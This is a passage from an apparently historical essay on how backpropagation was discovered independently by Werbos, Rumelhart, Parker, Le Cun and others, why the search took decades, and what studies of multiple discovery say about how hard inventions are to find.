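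The difficulty is that each year's error depends on the error before it. Suppose the model adds half of last year's error to this year's forecast. If the error for 1950 were larger by 1, the forecast for 1951 would rise by 0.5, so the error for 1951 would fall by 0.5 and the error for 1952 would rise by 0.25. A small change in any parameter therefore affects every later year through the errors in between. The errors are like hidden units because no one supplies correct values for them. One pass from the last year back to the first gives the effect of every parameter.

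To justify this, Werbos proved what he called the chain rule for ordered derivatives, which applies to any list of quantities in which each depends only on those before it. The ordered derivative of a quantity is its total effect on the final result, including effects that pass through later quantities in the list, whereas an ordinary partial derivative holds those later quantities fixed. Linnainmaa had used the same general rule for rounding errors in his Finnish thesis four years earlier, but there is no sign that Werbos knew of it.

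Paul Werbos completed his thesis in 1974. By then he had combined smooth functions, the chain rule and the calculation of derivatives backward from the output, and had used them to fit a model to data. He had also built the method, now called backpropagation, into a command in a statistics program available throughout MIT, and he later said it was first published in that program's manual.

Sources disagree on whether Werbos's thesis described how to train a neural network with his method. The National Space Society's biography says that the thesis proposed neural networks that would learn to plan from rewards. Schmidhuber maintains that the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks appeared in 1982 and was "not yet" in the thesis. Werbos's *Annotated List of Selected Papers on Neural Nets or Mind* lists that later publication as a 1981 conference paper on sensitivity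 analysis, published in a volume the following year. Even if Schmidhuber is right, the general theorem in the thesis covers networks as a special case, and Werbos had wanted to train networks from the beginning, so the dispute has little bearing on whether he had found the method.

### Rumelhart's generalised delta rule

Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, became interested in neural networks at a conference in June 1979. He and his colleague James McClelland arranged to spend six months reading the literature with Geoffrey Hinton, who was coming to San Diego as a postdoctoral researcher. Rumelhart concluded that the crucial test was the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, just as food might follow a light or a tone but not both together. No single unit can learn this pattern. Rumelhart knew the delta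 rule and knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors back through the layers using rules of thumb.

In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart recalled that his way in was to pretend that the units were linear. Suppose a single input x passes through a weight w₁ to a hidden unit and then through a weight w₂ to the output. If both units are linear, the output is w₂w₁x, and a small increase in w₁ raises it by w₂x times as much. If e is the correct output minus the actual one, the delta rule for w₁ becomes

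Δw₁ = η × e × w₂ × x

The product e × w₂ is the hidden unit's share of the error. A network like this is useless in itself, because w₂w₁ is just one number and a single weight could replace the pair. But the formula survives when one puts the S-shaped function back. For a small change, the curve behaves like a straight line with slope h(1 − h), where h is the hidden unit's output, so the rule needs only one more factor:

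Δw₁ = η × e × w₂ × h(1 − h) × x

If the hidden unit feeds several outputs, its error is the sum of the shares from each of them. The result is the backward rule that control engineers and numerical analysts had already found, but Rumelhart reached it by extending a learning rule rather than by simplifying a theory of flight paths. He still used calculus, but he used the delta rule to decide which derivatives to take.

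Rumelhart found the rule in 1982 and showed it to Hinton, who at first thought it would not work. The two wrote up their results in the spring of 1985. Rumelhart remembered their best-known paper as coming out that autumn, but *Nature* received it on 1 May 1986 and published it on 9 October. Since he was wrong by a year, his other dates may also be off. However, there is some support for the 1982 date, because Terrence Sejnowski, who was working with Hinton, recalled that Rumelhart showed him the method in 1983 and that he started running simulations with it at once.

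### What the 1986 paper demonstrated

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) to show that hidden units could learn to represent useful features that nobody had built in. In one test, a network received a row of six binary inputs and had to decide whether the right half mirrored the left. A single input on its own gives no evidence about symmetry, so a weighted sum of the inputs cannot solve the problem. Starting from small random weights, a network with two hidden units learned the task in 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

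The solution it reached is easy to check by hand. Rounded and scaled down, the weights into one hidden unit are 4, −1, 2, −2, 1 and −4. For the symmetrical pattern on, off, on, on, off, on, the sum is 4 + 2 − 2 − 4 = 0, and the unit stays off. If the last input is off instead, the sum is 4 and the unit switches on, which turns the output off. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so each of the eight possible left halves gives a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it switches on for patterns that give the first unit a negative sum.

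Another test used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to output the people who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality, age or parentage. After Rumelhart and his colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, it completed the remaining four correctly.

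Among the six hidden units that received information about the person, one distinguished the English from the Italians, another the generations, and another the branches of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so what the network learned about one family also helped it with the other. Four facts are a very small test of generalisation. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the four right answers, since picking one of 24 people at random each time would produce them about once in 330,000 attempts. But a network could get four facts right and still fail fairly often on others.

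The paper also extended the method to networks whose connections form loops. Running such a network for three steps is equivalent to running a network with three layers that all have the same weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues calculated the gradient for each layer, averaged the results for corresponding weights, and changed those weights together. Dreyfus later used the same correspondence between layers and moments in time to derive backpropagation from control theory. Rumelhart and colleagues had found the procedure themselves and cited none of the control theory work. Their paper has only four references: Rosenblatt's book, *Perceptrons* by Minsky and Seymour Papert, a 1985 paper by Le Cun, and their own longer chapter. They also noted that Parker and Le Cun had independently discovered variants of the procedure.

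### Parker's minimisation algorithm

Parker described his version in an invention report at Stanford in 1982, and in 1985 he wrote a technical report, *Learning Logic*, for an MIT centre that studied computing in economics and management. By 1989 he was running a small graphics software company from his home. In *Parker's Perceptions*, an interview with Swaine, he said that learning means minimising something, such as the number of errors, and that any network can be understood by asking which minimisation algorithm it carries out. He classed backpropagation as "parallel steepest descent", meaning ordinary gradient descent with the work spread over many simple units.

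This suggests that Parker came to the method from numerical optimisation, although he did not tell Swaine how he had reached it. He thought the new field consisted of parallel versions of familiar algorithms, and he considered an older one, Newton's method, better. Newton's method uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and Parker compared it to a skier who cuts across a hill instead of sliding straight down. He guessed that the brain used some form of it.

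Swaine printed a short demonstration program by Parker. It trains four units in two layers to compute two functions of a pair of inputs, including exclusive-or, the problem Rumelhart had singled out. In the backward pass, the program multiplies each unit's error by output × (1 − output) and by the connecting weight, as Rumelhart's rule does. So Parker certainly had the complete method by 1989. The program is poor evidence of what he had in 1982, because he could have revised it after reading the 1986 papers. The better evidence is that Rumelhart's group, who had good reason to check, accepted his discovery as separate from theirs.

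### Le Cun's targets for hidden units

Le Cun, then a doctoral student in Paris, published his method in French in 1985. An English version, *Learning processes in an asymmetric threshold network*, appeared the following year. His network used threshold units, which have no useful slope, so he could not pass derivatives back through them. Instead, he passed back targets, giving each hidden unit a desired state that depended on the desired states of the units it fed.

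In a simplified case, a hidden unit feeds two others through weights of 2 and −1, with "on" written as +1 and "off" as −1. If both of the other units should be on, the weighted sum of their targets is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, which is positive, so the hidden unit should be on too. If only the unit with the weight of −1 should be on, the sum is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3, so the hidden unit should be off. The delta rule, or a similar rule, can then train the hidden unit toward its target.

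The sum has the same form as the one in backpropagation, with targets in place of derivatives. Le Cun's procedure can fairly be called a variant of backpropagation because it also worked backward through the network and was meant for learning, but its units were not smooth, so it did not follow an exact gradient. Le Cun soon moved to smooth units, and in 1988 he presented backpropagation in a mathematical framework borrowed from optimal control and acknowledged Bryson and Ho's textbook.

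### Who could have learned from whom

Despite the later acknowledgement, Le Cun probably did not have control theory in mind all along, judging by the form of his first method. If he had adapted the backward equation from a textbook, he would have started with the smooth functions and derivatives that the equation requires, and would hardly have ended up with threshold units and targets. Similarly, Rumelhart would not have needed his detour through linear units if he had started from a formula for nonlinear systems.

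Werbos is harder to classify as an independent discoverer. He had taken a minor in decision and control for his master's degree in 1969, and he did his doctorate at Harvard, where Bryson and Ho had taught the backward calculation to engineers. This background is strong circumstantial support for the common-source view. Werbos may well have met the adjoint method in a lecture, and it may have made his translation of Freud easier, whether or not he remembered it.

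But Ho was as well placed as anyone to see the step from the control textbook to a learning network, and he apparently failed to recognise a relative of the method in his own book. This is only limited evidence that the step was not obvious, because only Werbos's side of the story is available, and a professor whose student abandons one project and proposes a grander one might ask for theorems in any case. Still, the episode suggests that besides knowing the mathematics, one had to think of a network's weights as something like the control settings of an aircraft.

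Werbos also remembered hearing a rumour at a party during his time at MIT that somebody had developed "continuous feedback", which calculated all the derivatives in a single pass. This could have been another discoverer, or news from the control engineers. The most likely explanation is that the rumour was about Werbos himself, since he had already put the method into software that the whole university could use, and he called it "dynamic feedback". The rumour is evidence that the idea was spreading by word of mouth in the 1970s, which citations don't record.

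The possibility that a discoverer had heard a rumour of someone else's work matters most for the discoveries of the 1980s. Parker wrote his report in 1982, the year Rumelhart found his rule, before Rumelhart had told many people about it. In 1983 Rumelhart took slides on backpropagation to a meeting in Pittsburgh, but decided at the last minute to speak about a different learning method. Le Cun's paper came out in 1985, and he could in principle have heard about Rumelhart's rule by then.

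According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, which relies on a 1989 account, Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery, and few people appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it. The survey does not give the date when Parker found Werbos's work. If he had read it before 1982, he would not be an independent discoverer, but there is no indication that he had.

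Rumelhart said in 1995 that he considered these independent discoveries, "at least three and maybe more". He said he had not known that Werbos had worked on the problem. He mentioned the control literature of the 1960s and was willing to believe that Amari had also found the method, though he thought Amari had not done anything with it. He conceded that his group should perhaps have searched harder for precursors. Rumelhart had an interest in being thought independent, but he also gave up any claim to have been first, which makes his account more credible.

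Rumelhart and Le Cun plainly shared a problem. *Perceptrons* had explained in 1969 what networks without trainable hidden units could not do, and both men worked on networks at a time of renewed interest in them. The shared problem helps to explain why several people found the answer within a few years of one another, but it did not supply that answer, which had been needed just as much for the previous decade.

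### Credit and counting

The people involved have argued for years about who deserves the credit, and the order of the discoverers depends on which date one uses:

| Discoverer | Found the method | Described it for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Amari | 1967, probably without the backward order | 1967 |
| Werbos | About 1971, by his own account | 1982, or 1974 on a generous reading of the thesis |
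| Rumelhart | 1982, by his own account | 1986, with Hinton and Williams |
| Parker | 1982 | 1985 report |
| Le Cun | By 1985, as a variant with targets | 1985 |

Schmidhuber disputes the usual story that neural network researchers solved the problem in the 1980s. In the latest version of his history, he credits Linnainmaa with first publishing backpropagation, in 1970, and Werbos with first applying it to neural networks, in 1982. He treats Kelley's 1960 work as a precursor and describes the 1986 paper as an experimental analysis of a known method. He objects mainly that several authors who republished the method in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work, even in surveys they wrote much later. Schmidhuber admits to an apparent conflict of interest, because his history features his own team prominently.

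In 2020 Schmidhuber criticised the Honda Prize for crediting Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that their group had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. Hinton did claim credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which in his view made it popular. Wadhwa (2024) reported in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point* that the argument resumed when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

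Despite the tone of their dispute, Hinton and Schmidhuber agree that others had backpropagation before Rumelhart. Schmidhuber objects to the rest of Hinton's claim, saying that Amari and Saito's network had learned internal representations almost two decades earlier. That is a good objection to calling the 1986 paper the first demonstration, but not to calling it the one that convinced people. His complaint about the later surveys also stands even if the 1986 omissions were innocent, since not knowing the history is no longer an excuse once someone has pointed it out.

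Who discovered a method first is a separate question from how many people discovered it independently. The earliest document containing the method establishes who was first, but counting separate discoveries requires knowing what each person had read and heard. An independent discovery made twelve years later counts as much as the first. Linnainmaa went without recognition for decades because his thesis was obscure, but that obscurity also makes it very unlikely that Rumelhart or Parker got the idea from him.

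A failure to cite earlier work reduces the number of independent discoveries only if the later author knew of that work before making the discovery. Schmidhuber says that both unintentional and intentional plagiarism still taint the field, though he accepts that the two differ. There is no evidence that Rumelhart had seen an earlier version of the method in 1982. If a discovery counts only when it includes the full method and the discoverer had no known contact with control theory, neural network researchers made at least one independent discovery, Rumelhart's, and probably a second, Parker's. Werbos's is a third if Freud really was his source. Amari and Le Cun each worked out a large part of the method on their own, and whether they count depends on how much of it a discoverer must have worked out.

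## How long the search took and what delayed it

The easy-to-find view needs more than a large number of discoverers. It also needs the search to have been short, and how long it took depends on when one starts the clock:

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The first mathematical model of a neuron, 1943 | Werbos's thesis, 1974 | 31 |
| ADALINE, 1960 | Werbos's own date for the idea, 1971 | 11 |
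| ADALINE, 1960 | Amari's training of hidden units, probably without the backward order, 1967 | 7 |
| Rumelhart's first serious interest, 1979 | Rumelhart's rule, 1982 | 3 |

The search for a way to train hidden units began in about 1960. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published their model well before then, in 1943. They treated a neuron as a switch and showed that networks of switches could carry out logic, but their neurons did not learn from errors. In 1961, J. K. Hawkins wrote in a review that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to teach those layers. Olazaran (1991) quotes this review in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, along with similar statements by Rosenblatt and others.

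Rumelhart needed three years, even though others had done a lot of the work before him. He started with the delta rule, a clear statement of the problem and some knowledge of how Rosenblatt had failed to solve it.

### How many people were looking

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort because the field was small and, for much of the period, almost nobody worked on the problem. Olazaran names about 25 people in the three main American projects of the early 1960s: nine with Rosenblatt at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, five with Widrow at Stanford University, and eleven at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built a machine called Minos. Many of them mainly built hardware. If all 25 worked for six years and spent a fifth of their time on training networks with more than one layer, they would have put in 30 researcher-years on that problem.

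That estimate leaves out smaller groups. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that perhaps as many as a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's model. If each group had three people, the same assumptions about time give a total of 360 researcher-years. Minsky later told Olazaran there had been "maybe thousands of projects", but he gave no source.

The best evidence for the years after 1966 is Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere's count of publications, which Olazaran reports. They estimated that the field had about 200 researchers before it grew rapidly in the late 1980s. If 50 to 200 people worked on neural networks from 1967 to 1981, and they spent 2% to 10% of their time on training hidden units, that adds 15 to 300 researcher-years.

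The search up to Rumelhart's discovery then took between 45 and 660 researcher-years. The shares of time that researchers spent on it are guesses, but even if everyone counted in the higher estimate had worked on nothing else, the total would be only 4,800 researcher-years. By 1988 the field had about 1,200 researchers, who could have done 660 researcher-years of work in less than seven months.

### What Rosenblatt and Widrow tried

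Rosenblatt's perceptrons usually had fixed, random connections into their hidden units and learned only in the final layer. In his 1962 book he also tried to train the earlier connections. He recognised that hidden units have no known correct state, and called his solution the "back-propagating error correction procedure". It started from the errors at the output and passed corrections back toward the input if changes to the final layer did not quickly remove those errors.

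Rosenblatt thus had the goal, the idea of passing corrections backward, and most of the modern name. But his procedure used partly random rules of thumb to decide which hidden units had contributed to an error. It did not calculate how much changing each unit would affect the final error, so he had no reason to expect that his corrections would together reduce it.

In practice, changing the earlier connections sometimes made results worse. When these connections changed too readily, the network moved to a new arrangement while the final layer was still adjusting toward a solution possible under the old one. Rosenblatt got better results by making the first layer change more slowly. He acknowledged that there was no quantitative theory of how such systems performed.

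Widrow's group built MADALINE, a machine in which several ADALINEs fed a device that took a majority vote. Suppose five ADALINEs have weighted sums of 0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.9 and −1.5. Their switches turn these into two votes for "on" and three for "off", so the machine outputs "off". If the correct output is "on", one more "on" vote is needed, and the third ADALINE can supply it with the smallest change. MADALINE therefore applied the delta rule only to that unit. In 1962 Widrow's student William Ridgway found that this method usually reached a solution if the machine was capable of one.

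The method worked because the designers knew exactly what the second layer did. If the second layer also learns, an extra vote may help, hurt or make no difference, depending on weights that keep changing. Widrow tried searching for a combination of first-layer changes that would correct the answer, and altering the second layer only if none did. He reported success with three units feeding one, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added first-layer unit, from eight with three units to about a billion with 30.

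A gradient would have made this search unnecessary, but MADALINE's switches had no slope from which to calculate one.

Widrow told Olazaran that his group had repeatedly tried and failed to train both layers, and that this failure, if anything, was why he stopped working on neural networks. By about 1966 he had moved on to antennas and telephone lines, where the delta rule worked well. The SRI group gave up around the same time. Nils Nilsson, its leading theorist, had also tried to train more than one layer but made little progress.

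Widrow's group returned to the problem in 1987 with a new learning rule for networks of switches. The next year David Andes, of the US Naval Weapons Center, replaced the switches with sigmoids, and according to Widrow and Lehr the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation. This was hardly an independent discovery, since the 1986 papers were already well known, but it suggests that Widrow's approach had needed only that one change to succeed.

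### Neurons as switches

One explanation for the choice of switches is that everyone believed real neurons were all-or-none devices. Werbos ran into this belief when he took his idea to Minsky in about 1971. By his account, he pointed to textbook recordings in which neurons fired in volleys of continuously varying strength, and Minsky answered that nobody would believe two non-biologists who contradicted the biologists' model. More than a decade later, Hinton's students still objected to backpropagation because they thought neurons could send only bits.

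Widrow, however, said he was doing engineering, not modeling nature, so biology does not explain why he chose switches. He had other reasons to use them. Switches are easier to compute than smooth functions, as Widrow and Lehr point out, and researchers of the time often thought of a network as a device for computing yes-or-no functions. ADALINE did learn from a smooth quantity, the error in its sum before the switch, but Widrow did not extend this to hidden units.

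Smooth units were also known in the 1960s, although Widrow recalled that nobody knew about them at the time. Rosenblatt's 1962 book analysed perceptrons with continuous outputs, Amari trained smooth hidden units in 1967, and Stephen Grossberg was publishing models with continuous variables in the same years. Grossberg did not arrive at backpropagation, and later objected that it would require the brain to transport weights from one set of connections to another, which he considered physically implausible.

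The use of switches best explains the failures at Stanford and SRI, where researchers wanted to reduce an error but could not get a useful slope from on-off units. It does not explain why researchers who already used smooth units failed to find the rule, since they also had to want a gradient and see how to calculate it.

### Fear of local minima

A local minimum is a set of weights from which every small change makes the error worse, even though a better set exists farther away. A network with hidden units can have local minima of this kind, although a single linear unit can't. Minsky told Olazaran that this was one reason he had thought Werbos's idea impractical. He said artificial intelligence researchers had learned from experience that such methods usually got stuck.

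Minsky's own experience may have misled him. According to Werbos, Minsky had once built an unpublished "jitters" machine, which estimated the effect of its parameters by changing them one at a time. This brute-force method failed. Its failure was a poor reason to distrust a method that finds the gradient with much less computation, but the mistake was easy to make before anyone had tried that method.

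Hinton resisted the method for longer, as he recalled in an interview in the mid-1990s. When Rumelhart showed it to him in 1982, he first objected that it could not break symmetry. If two hidden units start with identical weights, they receive identical corrections and remain identical. Small random starting weights solve this. Hinton then argued that the network would get stuck in local minima. He did try the method, to see whether a network would quickly relearn something it had partly lost. It did not, and he lost interest.

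Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units with a learning rule that he considered more beautiful. After more than a year of trying to improve it, he found that it got stuck in local minima too. He went back to backpropagation, but none of his students would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend. His first test asked a network to pass eight signals through three hidden units and reproduce them at the output. Hinton expected the hidden units to form a neat binary code, and he almost gave up again when they did not, before noticing that the network's error was zero.

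These objections delayed the acceptance of backpropagation more than its discovery. Minsky and Hinton were each responding to someone who already had the method. Nothing suggests that fear of local minima stopped Widrow, who used gradient descent every day. It may have discouraged others from looking, but those who never searched left little evidence of why.

Rumelhart and colleagues reported in 1986 that local minima had rarely caused trouble in their tests. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that the tests were too small to show how the method would do on larger problems, where such methods usually break down. The objection was reasonable at the time, but later work with much larger networks proved it wrong.

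### Slow computers

Minsky and Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons*, disagreed about whether the computers of 1970 were good enough. Minsky said they were perhaps too slow and expensive, since backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Papert wrote that researchers could easily have run the famous demonstrations of the 1980s in 1970, and he told Olazaran that they could have done so even in the 1960s.

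A rough calculation supports Papert. In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network learned to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. The network had 25 adjustable values and needed 45,200 presentations of examples. At 200 arithmetic operations per presentation, that is about 9 million operations. Rosenblatt had demonstrated a simulated perceptron in 1958 on the US Weather Bureau's IBM 704. At a cautious estimate of 5,000 operations a second, that computer would have taken about half an hour to run the 1986 demonstration.

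Getting time on such a computer was difficult. The 704 cost $2 million, and the SRI group had no computer for simulations until 1964, late in its project. Researchers therefore built their networks as physical machines. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 filled a room and adjusted each of its 512 weights with a separate motor. People will try fewer ideas if they have to wire up a second adjustable layer than if they can add it to a program.

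Slow computers therefore made experiments harder, but they did not prevent anyone from deriving the rule on paper. They better explain why nobody had much use for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that neural network hardware twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. If so, an earlier discovery might have had little practical use, and researchers who expected this had less reason to keep looking.

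### The quarrel over perceptrons

The best-known explanation for the delay is Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, which proved that networks without trainable hidden units had severe limits. They also gave their "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be sterile, although they called the question important to research. Many readers took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières write in *Neurons spike back* (2018) that supporters of "symbolic" AI, which builds intelligence from explicit rules and symbols, long mocked and ostracised neural network researchers.

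The quarrel was partly about money. Papert admitted that there had been some hostility behind the book, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money from going to neural networks. He later told the story as a fable in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, in which one of two sister sciences grows jealous when the rich Lord DARPA arrives, and Minsky and Papert go out as huntsmen to kill the other. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is said to have supplied about three quarters of American funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, and it favoured the symbolic approach.

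But the book came too late to explain the first failures, since Widrow's group and SRI had left the field by about 1966. Minsky had criticised perceptrons in public since around 1960, and Olazaran thinks that this had some effect before the book appeared. He argues in general that scientific controversies end when one side gathers more allies and resources, and that its technical superiority results from winning rather than causing it. Widrow and the SRI researchers, however, told him that they had got stuck on training networks with several layers. SRI was also running out of money.

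The quarrel explains the delay in the 1970s much better. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with shrinking funds until he died in 1971, and few people replaced those who had left. Werbos had the method but could not find a sponsor for it. In 1981 he suggested to Charles Smith at MIT that it could be used in neural networks. By Werbos's account, Smith called the idea workable but said Werbos was the wrong person to pursue it.

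*Perceptrons* may also have helped end the delay it had prolonged. Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert described the failure of single-layer networks so precisely that they gave later researchers a definite problem to solve. Rumelhart had read the book and concentrated on the exclusive-or problem, one of its standard examples.

### Difficulty or a mistaken assumption

The failures of the 1960s are evidence that backpropagation was not obvious. Widrow and Hoff understood what they needed and wanted it badly, but they did not find it. They had already invented one of the most useful rules in engineering, and Hoff later helped invent the microprocessor.

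To estimate how strongly their failure suggests that the rule was hard to find, suppose again that researchers find a rule at a constant average rate, this time per researcher-year. On the low estimate, they spent 30 researcher-years on the problem between 1960 and 1966 without finding an efficient general rule. If finding one took an average of 10 researcher-years, the chance of failing for that long would be 5%. If it took 100, the chance would be 74%, and if it took 1,000, 97%. The failure is therefore good evidence that the rule was not very easy to find, but it hardly distinguishes a fairly hard search from a very hard one. On the high estimate of 360 researcher-years, the failure is also good evidence against an average of 100, because the chance of failing would then be only 3%.

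This calculation treats every year of work as an independent attempt, which is doubtful if everyone made the same mistake. As long as Widrow's group insisted on switches, another ten years of clever rules for choosing which switch to correct might have added little. Once someone gave up switches, the remaining work could be short. Control engineers, who had never assumed them, were publishing the backward calculation in the same years. On this interpretation, the delay came from researchers' persistence with switches rather than from the number of possibilities they had to search.

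This is a better description of what happened at Stanford, but it does not mean the rule was easy to find. Working out which assumption to drop is part of design, and the switch seems the obvious one only because we know the answer. In 1965 a researcher could equally have suspected the training examples, the number of units or the idea of learning from errors. Grossberg dropped the switch and still did not arrive at backpropagation.

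Even so, this obstacle was much smaller than the definition of "hard to design" requires. A small field overcame it in one to two decades, and for much of that time hardly anyone was trying.

### An invention that nobody has yet made

An observer in 1966 would have seen six years of failure by able people, and could not have known whether they were making a mistaken assumption or looking for a very rare solution. Minsky and Papert guessed that the search was hopeless, but by 1966 researchers had already put in more than half the effort it would take. On the low estimate, they had worked 30 researcher-years by then and would work 15 more before Rumelhart's discovery. On the high estimate, the figures are 360 and 300.

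A search that has stalled for several years is therefore weak evidence that an invention is far off, especially if the searchers are few and all work in the same way. This applies to the method for continual learning that Sutton thinks is missing. But the search for backpropagation succeeded, and some searches stall because there is nothing to find, or nothing within reach, rather than because of a mistaken assumption. Backpropagation is a precedent only if there is some reason to think that today's researchers share a questionable assumption. One such reason would be that a neighbouring field does well without it.

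Adding researchers to a problem helps less than their number suggests if they all learn the same habits. Amari came to the problem of training hidden units from statistics, Werbos by way of Freud, and Rumelhart from psychology, while the largest teams of the 1960s gave up. The invention a field is looking for may also already exist. Fifteen years passed between the date Werbos gives for his idea and the paper that made backpropagation famous, and during that time most people in the field would have said that nobody knew how to train hidden units.

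## What multiple discovery says about difficulty

Sociologists have collected cases of repeated discovery for a century, and backpropagation fits the pattern well. A discovery can have several discoverers because it was easy, because many people were looking for it, or because historians later searched hard for its precursors. Inferring anything about difficulty from the number of discoverers requires separating these explanations.

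### A century of lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. In one of their examples, quoted on the website The Technium, Galileo in Italy and three other observers in Germany, Holland and England discovered sunspots in 1611, about three years after the telescope was invented.

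Merton later collected 264 multiples. He also argued that singletons would have been multiples if the first discoverer had not forestalled the others. One of his better arguments, as described by the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry about being beaten to a discovery, so they evidently believe that someone else would soon make it. This is reasonable evidence about crowded fields, where people know their rivals, but weaker evidence about someone like Linnainmaa, who knew of no rivals.

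Merton also saw that such lists leave out the people who worked on the same problem and failed, and usually nobody knows how many there were. The expected number of independent discoveries is the number of searchers, times the years each spends searching, times each searcher's yearly chance of success. Ten people with a 4% yearly chance each would make four discoveries in ten years, on average. So would a thousand people with a 0.04% yearly chance each, although the task is a hundred times harder for any one of them.

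### Whether chance is enough

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that the Poisson distribution could account for multiple discoveries. This distribution gives the chance of each number of events when they happen independently at a fixed average rate. Suppose a thousand researchers each solve one of a thousand open problems, chosen at random and without consulting one another. On average, 368 problems will go unsolved, 368 will be solved once, 184 twice, 61 three times, and 19 four or more times. More than a quarter of the problems are solved more than once, even though all are equally hard.

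The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the idea in 1978. According to his summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, the Poisson distribution reproduced almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The following year he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare the spirit of the times, individual genius and chance as explanations. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times. Simonton concluded, contrary to Merton, that if a Poisson model with a low average is right, progress is far from inevitable, because a large share of possible discoveries are never made, as with the 368 unsolved problems.

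The fit is good evidence that multiples need no special explanation, but weak evidence about how many problems go unsolved. Adding a thousand impossible problems that nobody works on would raise the share of unsolved problems in the example from 37% to 68%. The numbers of singletons, doubles and triples would stay the same, so one could not tell the two situations apart from a list of successes.

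Chance and difficulty are compatible explanations. Difficulty helps set the average rate of discovery, and chance determines how many people happen to succeed at that rate. Simonton's result therefore means that one can't infer a rule's difficulty directly from its number of discoverers, but can still ask which rates would make that number likely.

The economist Jacob Schmookler and the historian Edward Constant objected that many of the supposed multiples on these lists share a name but differ in substance. Constant's main example was the steam turbine. Gustaf de Laval built one in 1882 and Charles Parsons another in 1884, but de Laval's sent jets of steam against a single wheel, while Parsons's let the steam expand through many stages. Ogburn and Thomas also counted the conservation of energy as four independent formulations in 1847, a case that Kuhn's work makes doubtful.

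How much this objection matters depends on what one wants to know. De Laval and Parsons both got rotation from a flow of steam, which makes two successes at that problem but only one for each design. Similarly, Le Cun's method of passing targets back through a network of switches is evidence that people could find some way to train hidden units, but it is not a second discovery of the rule that Rumelhart found.

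### How often people duplicate one another

Lists of famous cases also leave out the ordinary discoveries that nobody duplicated. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate of duplication across whole fields. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. Although 63% had been beaten to a result at some point in their careers, only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten before they were finished.

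Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from a shared database where structural biologists deposit the protein shapes they work out. Deposits are usually confidential until publication, so the database also includes results from teams that finished second. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Another group looked for technical words that entered evolutionary medicine in more than one paper in the same year. They found 197 among 3,488 new words, or 5.6%, but this count includes words that the same authors introduced and used in two papers.

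Patents give a much lower figure. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office used to hold a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. The office decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the number of successful applications from roughly the same period (about 6.3 million). The count includes only cases where the applicants noticed the overlap and fought over it, so it probably misses most duplicated inventions.

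Clancy uses the academic figures to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If the chance of someone else making it is 2% to 3% per year, the probability that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%, so by this estimate most discoveries are not close to inevitable.

The most important discoveries seem to attract more researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. They also found far more teams working on proteins that looked promising beforehand. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If a discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year, the probability that nobody makes it for 20 years falls to 12%.

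Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, measured how often more than one person worked on the same important invention. He took about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline for 1800 to 1970 and researched the history of each. In 105 cases, more than one person had made a serious attempt or published a workable idea. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one person had succeeded or come close. He excluded obvious copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, developed after Hancock examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But he usually accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent.

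The rate varied little across the period or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. The law professor Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that different people invented almost every significant technology at or near the same time. He adds that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or experimental error. Nobody else may have made these discoveries because nobody was looking for them, however difficult they were.

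It is ordinary for an important invention to have two discoverers, even when it took a long struggle. Potter's examples of multiple discovery include the mechanical reaper, which inventors in England and Scotland tried to build more than 30 times between 1786 and 1831. If backpropagation is unusual, it is because many people found it even though few were trying to.

### A longer tail than chance predicts

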